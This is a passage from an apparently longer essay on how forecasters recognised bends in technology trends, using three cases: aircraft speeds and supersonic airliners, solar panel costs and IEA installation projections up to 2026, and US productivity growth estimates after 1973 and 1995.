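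In 1959 the White House nevertheless told the Air Force to drop its plan for 62 bombers and build only a prototype. Maurice Stans, President Eisenhower's budget director, was behind the decision. He knew that long-range missiles were coming and that the Air Force's budget was not growing fast enough to pay for both. He had no technical reason to think Mach 3 was out of reach, and the prototype flew at that speed in 1965. The best argument against the bomber came after his decision, in 1960, when a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 spy plane at the altitude where the B-70 was meant to fly. President Kennedy confirmed the cancellation in March 1961.

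The YF-12A, which held the speed record, was the fighter version of the aircraft that became the SR-71. The Air Force wanted 93 of them to defend the country against Soviet bombers, and the tests went very well. In one, a YF-12A flying at Mach 3.2 shot down a drone 120 miles away. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's analysts told him that the Soviet bomber threat did not justify such an aircraft and that slower, cheaper fighters would do. Congress voted money for the YF-12A for three years, but McNamara refused to spend it. In late 1966 he proposed scrapping the SR-71's tooling. Kelly Johnson, who had led the design, objected that the chance of an advanced interceptor or bomber based on the SR-71 would be "gone forever". By early 1970 workers had cut up the large jigs, and the metal sold for seven and a half cents a pound.

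The third project was an American supersonic airliner, launched by Kennedy in 1963 and to be built by Boeing. The government would lend $1.3 billion, and the programme's manager said that it would get all its money back by the 300th sale. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted the airliner down by 215 to 204. Opponents knew about the sonic boom and the engine noise, and Senator Gaylord Nelson had doubted that airlines would buy many. Environmental groups also said that its exhaust would damage the ozone layer. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1980) later judged that fear substantially overstated. Congress was right that demand would be weak, but neither side gave much thought to the price of fuel, which became one of the main reasons. Oil had cost about the same since 1947, and the first oil crisis was two years away.

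The three cancellations do not fit neatly into the definition of a first costly decision, which should be a response to a bend. Intel dropped Tejas because clock speeds were getting harder to raise, but Stans and McNamara thought a faster aircraft was possible and decided they didn't need it. Because they were the only customers, their decisions largely caused the bend.

Others were still spending money on the assumption that speeds would keep rising. According to Flight International, the airlines' trade association forecast in 1967 that airlines would need 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978. Many people at Boeing thought such aircraft would soon take passengers away from the new 747, so the company put the 747's flight deck above the main deck to make it a good freighter. Airlines took delivery of 14 Concordes, and Boeing had built 1,200 747s by the time Flight International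 published its account.

### The pause that forecasters expected

The United States had no supersonic airliner project after 1971, but official forecasters mostly thought the trend had paused rather than ended.

NASA's *The Outlook for Aeronautics* (1976) is the clearest example of a report still predicting faster airliners. A study group interviewed manufacturers, airlines, government offices and universities from August 1974 to September 1975 about aviation up to 2000. The report forecast an improved Concorde in 1985 and an advanced supersonic airliner, flying at up to 2,000 mph, in 1995. The industry consensus in *The Outlook for Aeronautics, Appendix B* (1976) also put the advanced airliner in 1995, with hypersonic transports some time after 2000.

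The group considered these answers too cautious because it had collected them during a recession, and wrote that such a view "tends to underestimate what is possible in the long term". It thought that NASA research could bring the 1995 date forward by five years or more. This change moved the forecast further from what actually happened, as with the chip roadmap of 2005.

The NASA group had some grounds for its forecast. Spending on aeronautical research had risen quickly between 1940 and 1955, and aircraft had improved quickly about fifteen years later. Spending levelled off around 1960, so the group expected few new designs between 1970 and 1985, and a revival after that if the government paid for one. A previous slowdown had ended this way, when jet engines raised the speed record after propellers no longer could. The group also assumed that oil would probably stay near its 1975 price,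 and could not have known about the second oil shock of 1979.

The model's weak point was that it assumed research spending would produce faster aircraft fifteen years later without accounting for demand. Customers had already told NASA what they wanted. In an appendix, NASA published a survey finding that performance, until then a major force behind new technology, was "not expected to play so dominant a role in the future". NASA would also receive the research money, and forecasting a permanent halt in speed gains would have weakened the case for that funding.

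Later forecasts became more conditional, but the next supersonic airliner stayed in them:

| Forecaster | Year | Supersonic airliners expected |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines' trade association | 1967 | 1,250 between 1972 and 1978 |
| NASA | 1976 | An advanced model in 1995 or several years earlier |
| Office of Technology Assessment | 1980 | About 400 between 1990 and 2010, if one proved viable |
| Douglas Aircraft Company | 1989 | 1,500 or more by 2025, the first between 2000 and 2010 |

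From 1976 onward, forecasts always put the first delivery of a new supersonic airliner at least ten years away. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, was the most careful of the four. It expected subsonic aircraft to dominate for the rest of the century, and noted that since the first jets, airliners had become more productive almost entirely by getting bigger. It estimated that a new supersonic airliner would burn at least 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile as a subsonic one, and would cost about 1.2 times as much to run with fuel at 50 cents a gallon and about 1.5 times as much at two dollars. But its chart of past costs showed the gap narrowing over the decades, and it thought this would probably continue. It advised Congress to keep the option open by paying for more research.

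NASA's supersonic cruise research programme ended in 1981. Four years later, the National Research Council's *Aeronautical Technology 2000* (1985) described a next-generation airliner that could cruise at up to Mach 2.5 and fly from Tokyo to San Francisco in four hours. The panel said it had ignored markets and politics, so the report described what engineers might achieve, and it would be unfair to judge it as a forecast. The White House's science office had meanwhile made long-distance supersonic flight one of three national goals in aeronautics.

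The Douglas Aircraft Company's *Study of High-Speed Civil Transports* (1989), which NASA commissioned, estimated a market for 1,500 or more 300-seat aircraft. It also found that the technology of the time could not produce a profitable one, that the designs were too loud for airport noise rules, and that coach passengers would choose ordinary flights if high-speed tickets cost even 10% to 20% more. Each of these findings was a good reason to doubt the market estimate, but the study treated them as problems for researchers to solve.

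NASA paid for that research from 1990 and closed the programme in 1999, after Boeing, which by then owned Douglas, had cut its own spending on the aircraft. 1999 is the best date for the end of official expectations of a new supersonic airliner. Around the same time, Flight International reported that neither Boeing nor Airbus was studying a supersonic airliner or foresaw a large need for one within twenty years. Some work on supersonic aircraft has continued. Airbus received a patent in 2015 for an aircraft that would fly at Mach 4.5, and the American company Boom Supersonic has been developing an airliner for Mach 1.7. Boom's airliner would be slower than Concorde, so even if it succeeds, it will not return speeds to the old trend.

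### People who recognized the change early

Robert Cockburn of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory, published his article in 1968, three years after the YF-12A's record and three years before the vote in Congress. He noted that military and civil speeds had both doubled every decade for more than fifty years, but argued that the causes of this growth had changed, so forecasters needed a new basis for prediction. Aircraft had become so expensive that companies increasingly chose which ones to develop on economic grounds, and speed was no longer the main incentive. He expected subsonic aircraft to remain the mainstay for many years and saw no imminent demand for hypersonic ones.

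He saw that the trend was ending, but he made the important mistake of overestimating what remained of it. He expected supersonic airliners to meet a growing demand on long international routes, and he thought air forces would want supersonic bombers. His article still counts as a first warning because he was right about why the trend was changing.

Airlines took longer to recognize the change. Flight International says that speed was near the top of most airlines' wish lists until the mid-1970s, when the fuel crisis moved operating costs above it. Senator Nelson had doubted the business case in the 1960s, but his doubts concerned one aircraft and a subsidy, and did not imply that speeds in general would stall. By about 1990, Invention & Technology described the episode as history and predicted that future aircraft would closely resemble those of the 1960s. Douglas had published its figure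 of 1,500 supersonic airliners only a year or so before.

### The dates of recognition and the earliest signs

Records and airliners need separate dates, because airliners stopped getting faster about seven years earlier.

| Kind of recognition | Records and military aircraft (bend in 1965) | Airliners (bend around 1958) |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1968, Cockburn: 3 years | 1968, Cockburn: 10 years |
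| First costly decision | 1959, B-70: 6 years early | 1971, American airliner: 13 years |
| Forecast revision | No standard forecast existed | 1999, NASA ends its programme: about 41 years |

The 41 years are counted from 1958, but until Congress voted in 1971, a forecaster could reasonably have treated 1958 as the start of an ordinary wait for the next generation of airliners. Counting from 1971 gives 28 years, still far longer than the three years the chip industry took to cut its forecast. Chip forecasters could check their figures against new products every year, while aviation forecasters were predicting an aircraft twenty years away, so nothing that happened in the following year could prove them wrong.

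A drop in research spending was one of the earliest signs of the slowdown. By NASA's count, the US government spent more than $560 million on aeronautical test facilities between 1940 and 1955, but only $130 million in the next fifteen years, in 1975 dollars. The drop began a decade before the last big speed record. But it was an ambiguous sign, because it was consistent with both a pause that more money could end and a permanent loss of interest.

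The number of fast aircraft that customers bought was a better indicator than the speed record. In August 1957 the Air Force cancelled its Mach 3.7 fighter before any had flown. It then planned for 62 B-70s but got two, and for 93 interceptors based on the YF-12A but got three test aircraft. Meanwhile, the record was still climbing by more than 100 mph a year, and newspapers reported each new record. Anyone counting orders for Mach 3 aircraft could have seen by 1961 that the bomber, at least, had no buyer.

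## Solar power costs and the slowdowns that forecasters kept expecting

Aviation forecasters waited decades for a trend to resume, but solar forecasters made the opposite mistake and kept expecting a slowdown that did not come. The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*, the field's standard reference, projected for more than twenty years that yearly solar installations would level off near their latest figure, and they kept rising. Installations are falling in 2026, so forecasters have to decide whether the slowdown has arrived.

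Solar power has two main measures, the price of a panel (or module) and the capacity installed each year. The price stalled once, from about 2004 to 2008, while installations were growing quickly.

### How a learning curve works

The cost of many manufactured goods falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed this rule in 1936. Forecasters write it as

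cost = C₀ × (X / X₀)^(−b)

where X is everything the industry has made so far, C₀ is the cost when that total stood at X₀, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the saving per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% means that b is 0.32. The cost is then 80% of its starting value after one doubling, 51% after three and about 11% after ten. Ten doublings are a 1,024-fold increase in output, which only a product that starts very small can manage. For solar panels, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey puts the historical learning rate at 20% to 25% (Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*).

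A learning curve predicts cost from output, not from time. But the energy generated by solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022). At that rate, output doubles every 1.9 years, and a 20% learning rate cuts cost by 11% a year, close to the roughly 10% a year that solar costs actually fell. As long as output grows at a constant rate, a learning curve gives nearly the same forecast as assuming that cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

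Moore's law, which ties costs to time, and Wright's law, which ties them to cumulative output, give different forecasts when output stops growing exponentially. Suppose an industry has made 500 units and goes on making 100 a year. Its cumulative output takes five years to double, then ten, then twenty, so under Wright's law its costs fall ever more slowly. A forecaster who expects annual solar installations to level off should therefore expect prices to fall more slowly too. Wright's law does not prove that making more panels causes all of the savings, because output partly reflects research and investment, and lower prices also increase sales.

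### The pause in module prices

A watt of solar capacity, measured in full sunlight, cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report these figures in *How predictable is technological progress?*, along with an average fall in cost of about 10% a year since 1980.

That average includes a long pause. In 2004 Germany improved the guaranteed prices it paid for solar electricity, and demand for panels outgrew the supply of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar cells. Producers had built their plants mainly for the chip industry, and a new plant took two or three years to build. The spot price of polysilicon rose above $400 a kilogram in 2008, about ten times its level before the shortage. Modules stayed at roughly $4 a watt in 2013 money, although world solar capacity grew from about 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts).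 Then new silicon plants opened just as the financial crisis hit, and prices collapsed.

An observer's estimate of the learning rate depended heavily on which years they used:

| Years | Module price per watt | Doublings of capacity | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | $4 to $4 | 2.0 | 0% |
| 2008–2013 | $4 to $0.82 | 3.1 | 40% |
| 2004–2013 | $4 to $0.82 | 5.1 | 27% |

The prices for 2004 and 2008 are approximate, but no reasonable correction would bring the first two rows together.

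Gregory Nemet, an energy researcher at the University of Wisconsin, tested in 2009 whether recent costs were still compatible with earlier forecasts. Wind costs were within the expected range, but solar costs were not. He did not conclude that the solar trend had ended, but he showed that the estimated subsidy needed to make solar competitive varied more than tenfold depending on the years used to fit the curve. His test thus indicated a bend in the solar trend just before prices began to fall faster than ever.

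Some investors lost money by betting that silicon would stay expensive. Solyndra, a California company, designed panels that contained no polysilicon, which was a large advantage in 2008. The US government guaranteed a $535 million loan to the company in 2009, but it went bankrupt in 2011 after ordinary panels became much cheaper.

It is harder to say whether the fall after 2008 was a true bend, because a price can fall quickly just by returning to its old trend. If a price stands still for four years while its trend falls 10% a year, it ends up 52% above the trend line. It then has to fall 19% a year to get back to the line in four more years, and anyone who looks only at those years will think the pace has roughly doubled. Module prices fell 27% a year from 2008 to 2013 and went well below the old line, which would have put them at about $1.55, so the trend did bend on a chart against time.

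Most of this bend disappears when price is plotted against output, because installations had also sped up. A 25% learning rate from 2004 gives a price of 91 cents in 2013, not far above the actual 82. Later figures suggest that learning also became somewhat faster. The cost of building large solar plants fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025, according to Kizhakedath's *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (2026), while world capacity grew about sixtyfold to 2,393 GW. That is a saving of about 30% per doubling of capacity, although it covers whole plants, not just modules.

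Silicon became scarce again in 2021 and module prices rose a little. Ajay Gambhir, a researcher at Imperial College London, told Quartz that there "could be floors these prices smash into". By 2024 Chinese factories were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt. A silicon shortage caused both pauses. It was visible in the price of silicon, and companies were building plants to make more. Observers who checked those plants had a better reason to expect module prices to resume falling than they could get from the module price data.

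### Two decades of flat projections

Installations never paused in this way, though the IEA always projected that they would. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew a chart that became famous among energy analysts, with one line for each edition of the *World Energy Outlook*. Each line starts at the latest actual figure for yearly installations and then runs roughly flat. According to Koomey, the agency raised its starting point every year but hardly changed the projected trend. It treated each year's growth as a one-time jump, with no growth to follow.

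| IEA publication | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *World Energy Outlook 2010* | 180 GW in total by 2024 | Reached in early 2015 |
| *World Energy Outlook 2015* | 1,405 GW in total by 2050 | 1,610 GW by 2023 |
| *World Energy Outlook 2018* | 90 GW a year by 2035 | 593 GW in 2024 |
| Market update, May 2021 | 145 GW in 2021, 162 GW in 2022 | Roughly 175 and 240 GW |

Evans and Viisainen (2024) report in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* that the world passed the 2015 edition's 2050 projection 27 years early. The 2018 edition is in some ways worse, because it projected a decline from the roughly 100 GW a year that the world was already installing, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) pointed out. Counts of capacity differ by up to a fifth, partly because some agencies measure what the panels can produce and others measure what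 reaches the grid, but the forecast errors are far larger.

The agency's five-year forecasts had the same shape. *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans 2016) tracks them for all renewable power, which grew mostly through wind and solar. The world added a record 153 GW in 2015. In 2016 the agency said it had "significantly increased" its forecast, raising the five-year total by 13%, but it still expected additions to fall to 148 GW in 2016, 134 GW in 2017 and 131 GW in 2018. Actual additions were about 165, 178 and 180 GW. As with the chip roadmap, an earlier revision had gone in the wrong direction, with the agency cutting its forecast for 2016 from 132 GW in the 2013 report to 124 GW in the 2015 report.

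By 2015, critics were saying publicly that the IEA's projections were wrong. Christian Breyer, a professor of solar economy at Lappeenranta University of Technology in Finland, spoke of "serious errors and inadequately low forecasts" in pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). A year later he told Evans that the agency had assumed a market without growth for twenty years and had been wrong each time. He blamed cautious policy assumptions and plant cost estimates that he said were 20% to 30% too high.

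The long-run projection finally changed in the 2020 edition, when the agency re-examined what solar developers pay to borrow and concluded that solar power was 20% to 50% cheaper than it had thought. Borrowing costs matter so much because almost all of a solar plant's cost comes before it sells any electricity. The 2020 edition's main scenario had yearly installations setting new records from 2022 onward, whereas earlier editions had them leveling off. Evans (2021), in *'Exceptional new normal'*, reported that in May 2021 the agency raised its forecast of wind and solar growth by more than 25% from six months earlier, and its forecast for China by 45%. The 2024 edition projected more than 16,000 GW of solar capacity in 2050, about 30% more than the previous year's edition and nearly eleven times the 2015 figure.

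### The agency's defence

The IEA's answer is that its long-run figures are scenarios and that none of them "should be viewed as a forecast". Its main scenario shows what would happen if governments kept to the policies they already had or had announced. By this reasoning, the scenario was not wrong just because many governments later adopted stronger policies. Paolo Frankl, who headed the agency's renewable energy division, made a version of this argument in 2016, saying that solar and wind had become cheap but still needed policy support to survive under the market rules of the time.

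Koomey replied that policies had produced rapid growth for a decade, so constant policies should produce more growth, and that it was odd for growth to stop in the very year a projection begins. Installing 100 GW a year for twenty years would also have taken the world from about 500 to 2,500 GW, which at historical learning rates would cut costs by 40% to 50% and presumably increase demand. Koomey suspected that the modellers had put arbitrary limits on the share of wind and solar power. In an earlier study of the US government's energy model, he and his colleagues had found three layers of such limits holding wind power down.

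The five-year reports are harder to defend, because the agency called their figures forecasts and they also showed growth stopping. From 2015 the agency also published an "accelerated case", in which growth was higher if governments removed certain obstacles. This acknowledged uncertainty, but the main forecast was too low so regularly that it can't have been the middle of the likely range.

Even the IEA's most ambitious scenarios were too low. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, summarizing in pv magazine (2025) their study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, reported that the editions were largely accurate on total energy demand but largely underestimated renewable power, above all solar. In the 2022 edition's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, yearly solar installations peak at 657 GW in 2040. The world roughly reached that level about fifteen years earlier, installing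 634 GW in 2025 by the IEA's count and 664 GW according to Kizhakedath's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

The three researchers are not neutral, since their own models have the world running mostly on solar power, with 63,400 GW by 2050. But Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who often criticizes climate scenarios, reached a similar view from their data. In *Hits and Misses* (2025), he accepts that scenarios are not predictions but argues that they must be plausible to be useful. He also points out that actual nuclear growth has trailed every one of the agency's goal-based scenarios since 2010, so the agency underestimated solar, whose costs were falling fast, but not clean energy in general.

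### Whether other forecasters did better

Commercial forecasters came closer but were also usually low. BloombergNEF, a research company, forecast in 2019 that the world would install 124 to 157 GW of solar in 2021. By early 2021 it had raised the range to 160 to 209 GW, and the outcome fell within it. At about the same time the IEA forecast 145 GW, less than BloombergNEF's low case. Wood Mackenzie, also a research company, did worse than either. In 2019 it expected installations to stay at 120 to 125 GW a year until 2024, but the world installed about 135 GW in 2020, during the pandemic. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021) collected these figures and added that BloombergNEF itself had noted that its forecasts tended to be close to or well below the real numbers.

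Forecasters also underestimated how fast costs would fall. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of the decline in solar system costs between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams whose models help to inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, which compounds to an 80% drop over the decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

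Many of these models contain a learning curve, so their errors came largely from the floor costs that modellers added, below which solar power could never fall, and from their limits on how fast anyone could build it. Without such limits, a model given future costs in advance will build implausible amounts of whatever becomes cheapest. But a floor cost is a forecast that the decline will stop, and actual prices repeatedly fell below the floors. Critics also underestimated the decline. In 2016 Tim Buckley of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis told Evans that the IEA's assumed cost decline of 4% a year was far too slow, and suggested 5% to 10%.

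Gambhir's explanation, which he gave to Quartz, is that experts risk being laughed at if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar power had just had one. An expert who wrongly forecasts a modest decline is less likely to be laughed at, because many others make the same mistake.

### Testing extrapolation against experts

Researchers can test a forecasting method by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available before some past date and comparing it with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas this way on 62 technologies. Wright's learning curve gave the best forecasts, closely followed by a constant yearly rate of cost decline.

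Farmer and Lafond then asked how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, so that each year's change is a fixed trend plus a random shock whose effect stays. They estimated the trend from only the five latest yearly changes, forecast up to twenty years ahead, and repeated this from every possible starting year for 53 technologies, which gave 6,391 forecasts. In theory the squared error should grow in proportion to

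τ + τ² / m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of past changes used. The first term comes from new shocks and the second from having misjudged the trend. With five changes and a twenty-year forecast, the terms are 20 and 80, so misjudging the trend accounts for four fifths of the error. With 33 changes, as for solar modules, they are 20 and 12.

The actual squared errors grew with time, as the formula implied, but were about twice the size it predicted because a shock in one year tended to continue into the next. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, their model predicted the spread of errors well. The data contained bends, but they were not large or frequent enough to make the forecasts useless.

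This result looks a little better than it is, for two reasons. Progress at horizons beyond eleven years was somewhat slower than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test. Farmer and Lafond also dropped the 13 of their original 66 technologies whose costs had not clearly improved over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out.

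"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year from 2013, with a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Its formula gives a central forecast for 2024 of 27 cents per watt in 2013 money, with a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.28. The Chinese factory price in 2024 was about 7 or 8 cents in the same money, well below the central forecast but just inside the range.

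*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested expert judgement and extrapolation against the real 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The experts had forecast cost ranges in surveys between 2007 and 2016, while the extrapolated ranges came from four statistical models, based on either output or time, using data available at earlier dates. The models' 90% ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods were too pessimistic for five of the six. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers warn against a general conclusion, since six related technologies over at most ten years are a small sample.

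Experts are more useful when forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics rather than its future price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which experts rated how complex a technology is and how much each site needs a custom design. The researchers used the record of similar technologies to convert these ratings into learning rates. The resulting cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power.

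Way and colleagues applied the learning-curve version of Farmer and Lafond's method to solar, wind and batteries, and most later costs fell inside its 95% ranges. But they used the actual figures for later installations. Anyone forecasting solar costs in 2010 would also have had to forecast installations, which the IEA got wrong.

### The fall in 2026

The IEA expects the world to install 547 GW of solar in 2026, down 14% from 634 GW in 2025, which would be the first fall in over a decade by its count. BloombergNEF expects 556 GW. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports both figures and attributes the fall mainly to a 37% drop in China. In 2025 China began to make new solar and wind plants sell their power on the open market, often at much lower prices than the government had guaranteed. Sources disagree about when installations last fell. *Global solar PV additions to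 fall in 2026 for first time* (Power Technology, 2026) dates the last fall to 2018, while others find none in two decades.

BloombergNEF gave the first warning in December 2025, when it forecast a pullback led by China. It was right about the direction and the reason but underestimated how large the pullback would be. Between August and November 2026, it cut its forecast for the year by 14%, from 649 GW to 584 GW in October (*BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026*, 2026) and then to 556 GW in November.

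Part of the fall is probably temporary. Chinese developers hurried to finish plants before the new rules took effect in June 2025, and the country installed about 93 GW in May and 14 GW in June. That rush made 2025 look stronger and 2026 weaker. A similar rush to beat the end of subsidies in 2020 had helped persuade the IEA that Chinese growth would slow, and the agency soon had to raise its forecast.

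Neither the IEA nor BloombergNEF expects solar installations to return to the growth of 2020 to 2025, which was about 36% a year. The IEA projects 632 GW of installations in 2030 and BloombergNEF 658 GW, or growth of about 4% a year from the 2026 level. BloombergNEF also finds that several large markets are close to saturation, with operators having to switch plants off for more hours and sell their power at lower prices. The IEA forecasts 3.6 TW of new capacity from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). At a 20% learning rate, that much new capacity would lower costs by about a quarter over six years, or less than 5% a year, which is half the historical pace. The trend of prices over time would therefore bend even if the learning curve still held.

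The agency has a long record of forecasting slowdowns that didn't happen, which is a reason to doubt it. In early November 2026, just before these forecasts came out, Hannam (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, described a new book about the agency's underestimates. This time, though, installations have already fallen, the cause is known, and a forecaster with a better record agrees with the agency.

Arithmetic also suggests a bend, because growth could not have continued at 36% a year for much longer. Another five years at that rate would take yearly installations to nearly 3,000 GW in 2030, and panels installed in that one year would supply more than a tenth of the electricity the world uses now. Nobody can say where growth will settle, because S-curves fitted to a technology's early growth tend to put the ceiling too low. The critics' own forecasts may turn out too high. Lopez and his colleagues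 expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, over 50% more than either current forecast for 2030.

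## US productivity growth after 1973 and after 1995

Economists who forecast US productivity were slow to see bends that had already happened, whereas solar forecasters kept predicting a bend that did not come. Growth in output per hour slowed around 1973, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again around 2005, and each time the standard forecasts took years to catch up. What people believed is better documented for productivity than in any other case, because official bodies published dated estimates of the long-run trend and economists have since reconstructed the data that forecasters had at the time.

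### What labour productivity measures

Economists usually measure labour productivity, or output per hour, without farms, where the weather moves output from year to year. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) distinguishes it from total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together. The two are related by

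productivity growth = TFP growth + α × growth in capital per hour

where α is capital's share of income, roughly a third. If equipment per hour grows 3% a year and TFP grows 1%, labour productivity grows 2%.

TFP is closer to what most people mean by technical progress, but economists also treat labour productivity as a broad measure of it. In standard growth theory, firms keep adding equipment only because better technology keeps making it worthwhile, so in the long run technical progress drives growth in both TFP and equipment per worker. This section uses labour productivity partly because, according to Edge and colleagues, very few real-time estimates of long-run TFP growth survive.

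The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) gives average growth for each period since the Second World War:

| Period | Growth a year | Years for output per hour to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1972 | 2.9% | 24 |
| 1973–1996 | 1.5% | 47 |
| The next ten years | 2.9% | 24 |
| The 15 years to 2022 | 1.6% | 44 |

These differences matter a great deal over a working life, but they are hard to see in the quarterly figures. Kahn and Rich report in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* that annualized quarterly productivity growth was above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters between 1947 and 2006. Productivity also tends to fall in recessions and jump in recoveries, so several good quarters in a row may only mean that a recession has ended.

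### The slowdown after 1973

In early 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers put trend productivity growth at 2.8% a year, up from 2.5% the year before. It lowered the figure to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. The Council took about six years after 1973 to reach the new trend, and it made almost half of the total cut in 1979.

Academic economists were not much faster. William Nordhaus of Yale published "The Recent Productivity Slowdown" in 1972, blaming much of the slowdown on workers moving into industries with low productivity. But George Perry of the Brookings Institution was still very optimistic about the trend in 1977, and Edge and colleagues date the beginnings of a consensus on the slowdown to the end of the decade. Many economists think the delay contributed to double-digit inflation, because the Federal Reserve overestimated how fast the economy could grow and kept interest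 rates too low.

The Council later partly reversed itself, returning its projection to 2.1% in 1983 and keeping it between 1.8% and 2.1% until 1991, although actual growth remained slow. The later figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because they cover only nonfarm business and the next six to nine years. A projection made just after a recession also includes some catch-up growth, which could explain the 1983 figure but not eight years of optimism. The Council works for the president, who benefits from forecasts of fast growth.

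### A rule that describes how forecasters learn

Edge and colleagues wanted to know whether a simple formula could reproduce these estimates. Their working paper came out in 2004 and a journal published it in 2007. The rule is

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

where λ is the fixed share of each year's surprise that forecasters treat as news about the trend.

After a lasting change in the trend, the remaining error shrinks by a factor of (1 − λ) each year. Half of it is gone after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − λ) years. The table shows what happens, leaving noise aside, when the trend falls from 3% to 1.5%:

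| Years after the fall | λ = 0.08 | λ = 0.115 | λ = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.88% | 2.83% | 2.67% |
| 5 | 2.49% | 2.31% | 1.93% |
| 10 | 2.15% | 1.94% | 1.63% |
| Years to learn half of the change | 8.3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

The best λ depends on how much the trend moves compared with the accidents around it. If φ is the variance of yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the accidents, then

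λ = (φ / 2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1)

A λ of 0.115 implies that the trend typically moves about an eighth as much in a year as temporary shocks move growth. If those shocks are typically 1.5 points, the trend moves about 0.2 points a year. A sudden fall of 1.5 points in the trend is about eight times the usual yearly change, so a forecaster who uses this rule is poorly prepared for an abrupt bend.

The right value of λ is quite uncertain. Edge and colleagues took their benchmark of 0.115 from one earlier study and their high value of 0.22 from another. In a third study, the 90% confidence range included zero, the value at which the trend never changes.

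Even so, the benchmark rule fits the published forecasts well. Its estimates followed every turning point in a survey of private forecasters between 1995 and 2004 and stayed close to the Council's figures in the late 1970s. The high value gave estimates that fluctuated much more than the actual forecasts.

Williams (2026), one of the rule's three designers and now head of the New York Fed, reports in the speech *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* that the rule has continued to track forecasters in the twenty years since it was built. He concludes that slow recognition is "not due to a failure of imagination" but consistent with how the data behave. That is a fair defence of forecasters who had only the productivity figures, but it does not rule out that they could have learned faster from other evidence.

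### The acceleration after 1995

Three sets of published estimates cover the next bend. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) advises Congress, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters is a regular poll, now run by the Philadelphia Fed. Edge and colleagues collected the estimates that each published early in the year:

| Year | CBO | Council | Survey (mean) | Rule, λ = 0.115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
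| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Productivity began to grow faster in the mid-1990s, yet forecasters lowered their estimates slightly in 1997. The Council of Economic Advisers barely changed its estimate until 2000, when it raised the figure by 0.7 percentage points.

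Some of this delay came from the data. In January 1997, statisticians estimated that productivity had grown 0.7% in 1996. They raised that estimate to 1.3% a year later, 2.5% in January 1999 and 2.7% in January 2000. An economist in early 1997 would therefore have seen no acceleration in the data, because growth in 1995 and 1996 appeared to be below its average for the previous two decades.

Data revisions explain only part of the delay. When Edge and colleagues ran their rule on data as corrected by 2004, it gave 1.7% for 1995 and only 1.9% for 2000. Better data would have removed the dip in 1997, but noise would still have made the rule slow to detect the change. In the 1970s, data errors helped by making the slowdown look worse than it did later. The rule's estimate fell by 1.2 points between 1970 and 1980 on the data of the time, but by 0.6 points on corrected data.

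The jump in 2000 also came partly from the new definition of investment, which counted software. When the Survey asked its members in autumn 1999 how much the revision had changed their long-run forecasts, the average answer was about 0.2 points. The mean forecast rose 0.7 points that year, so most of the increase came from forecasters changing their minds about productivity.

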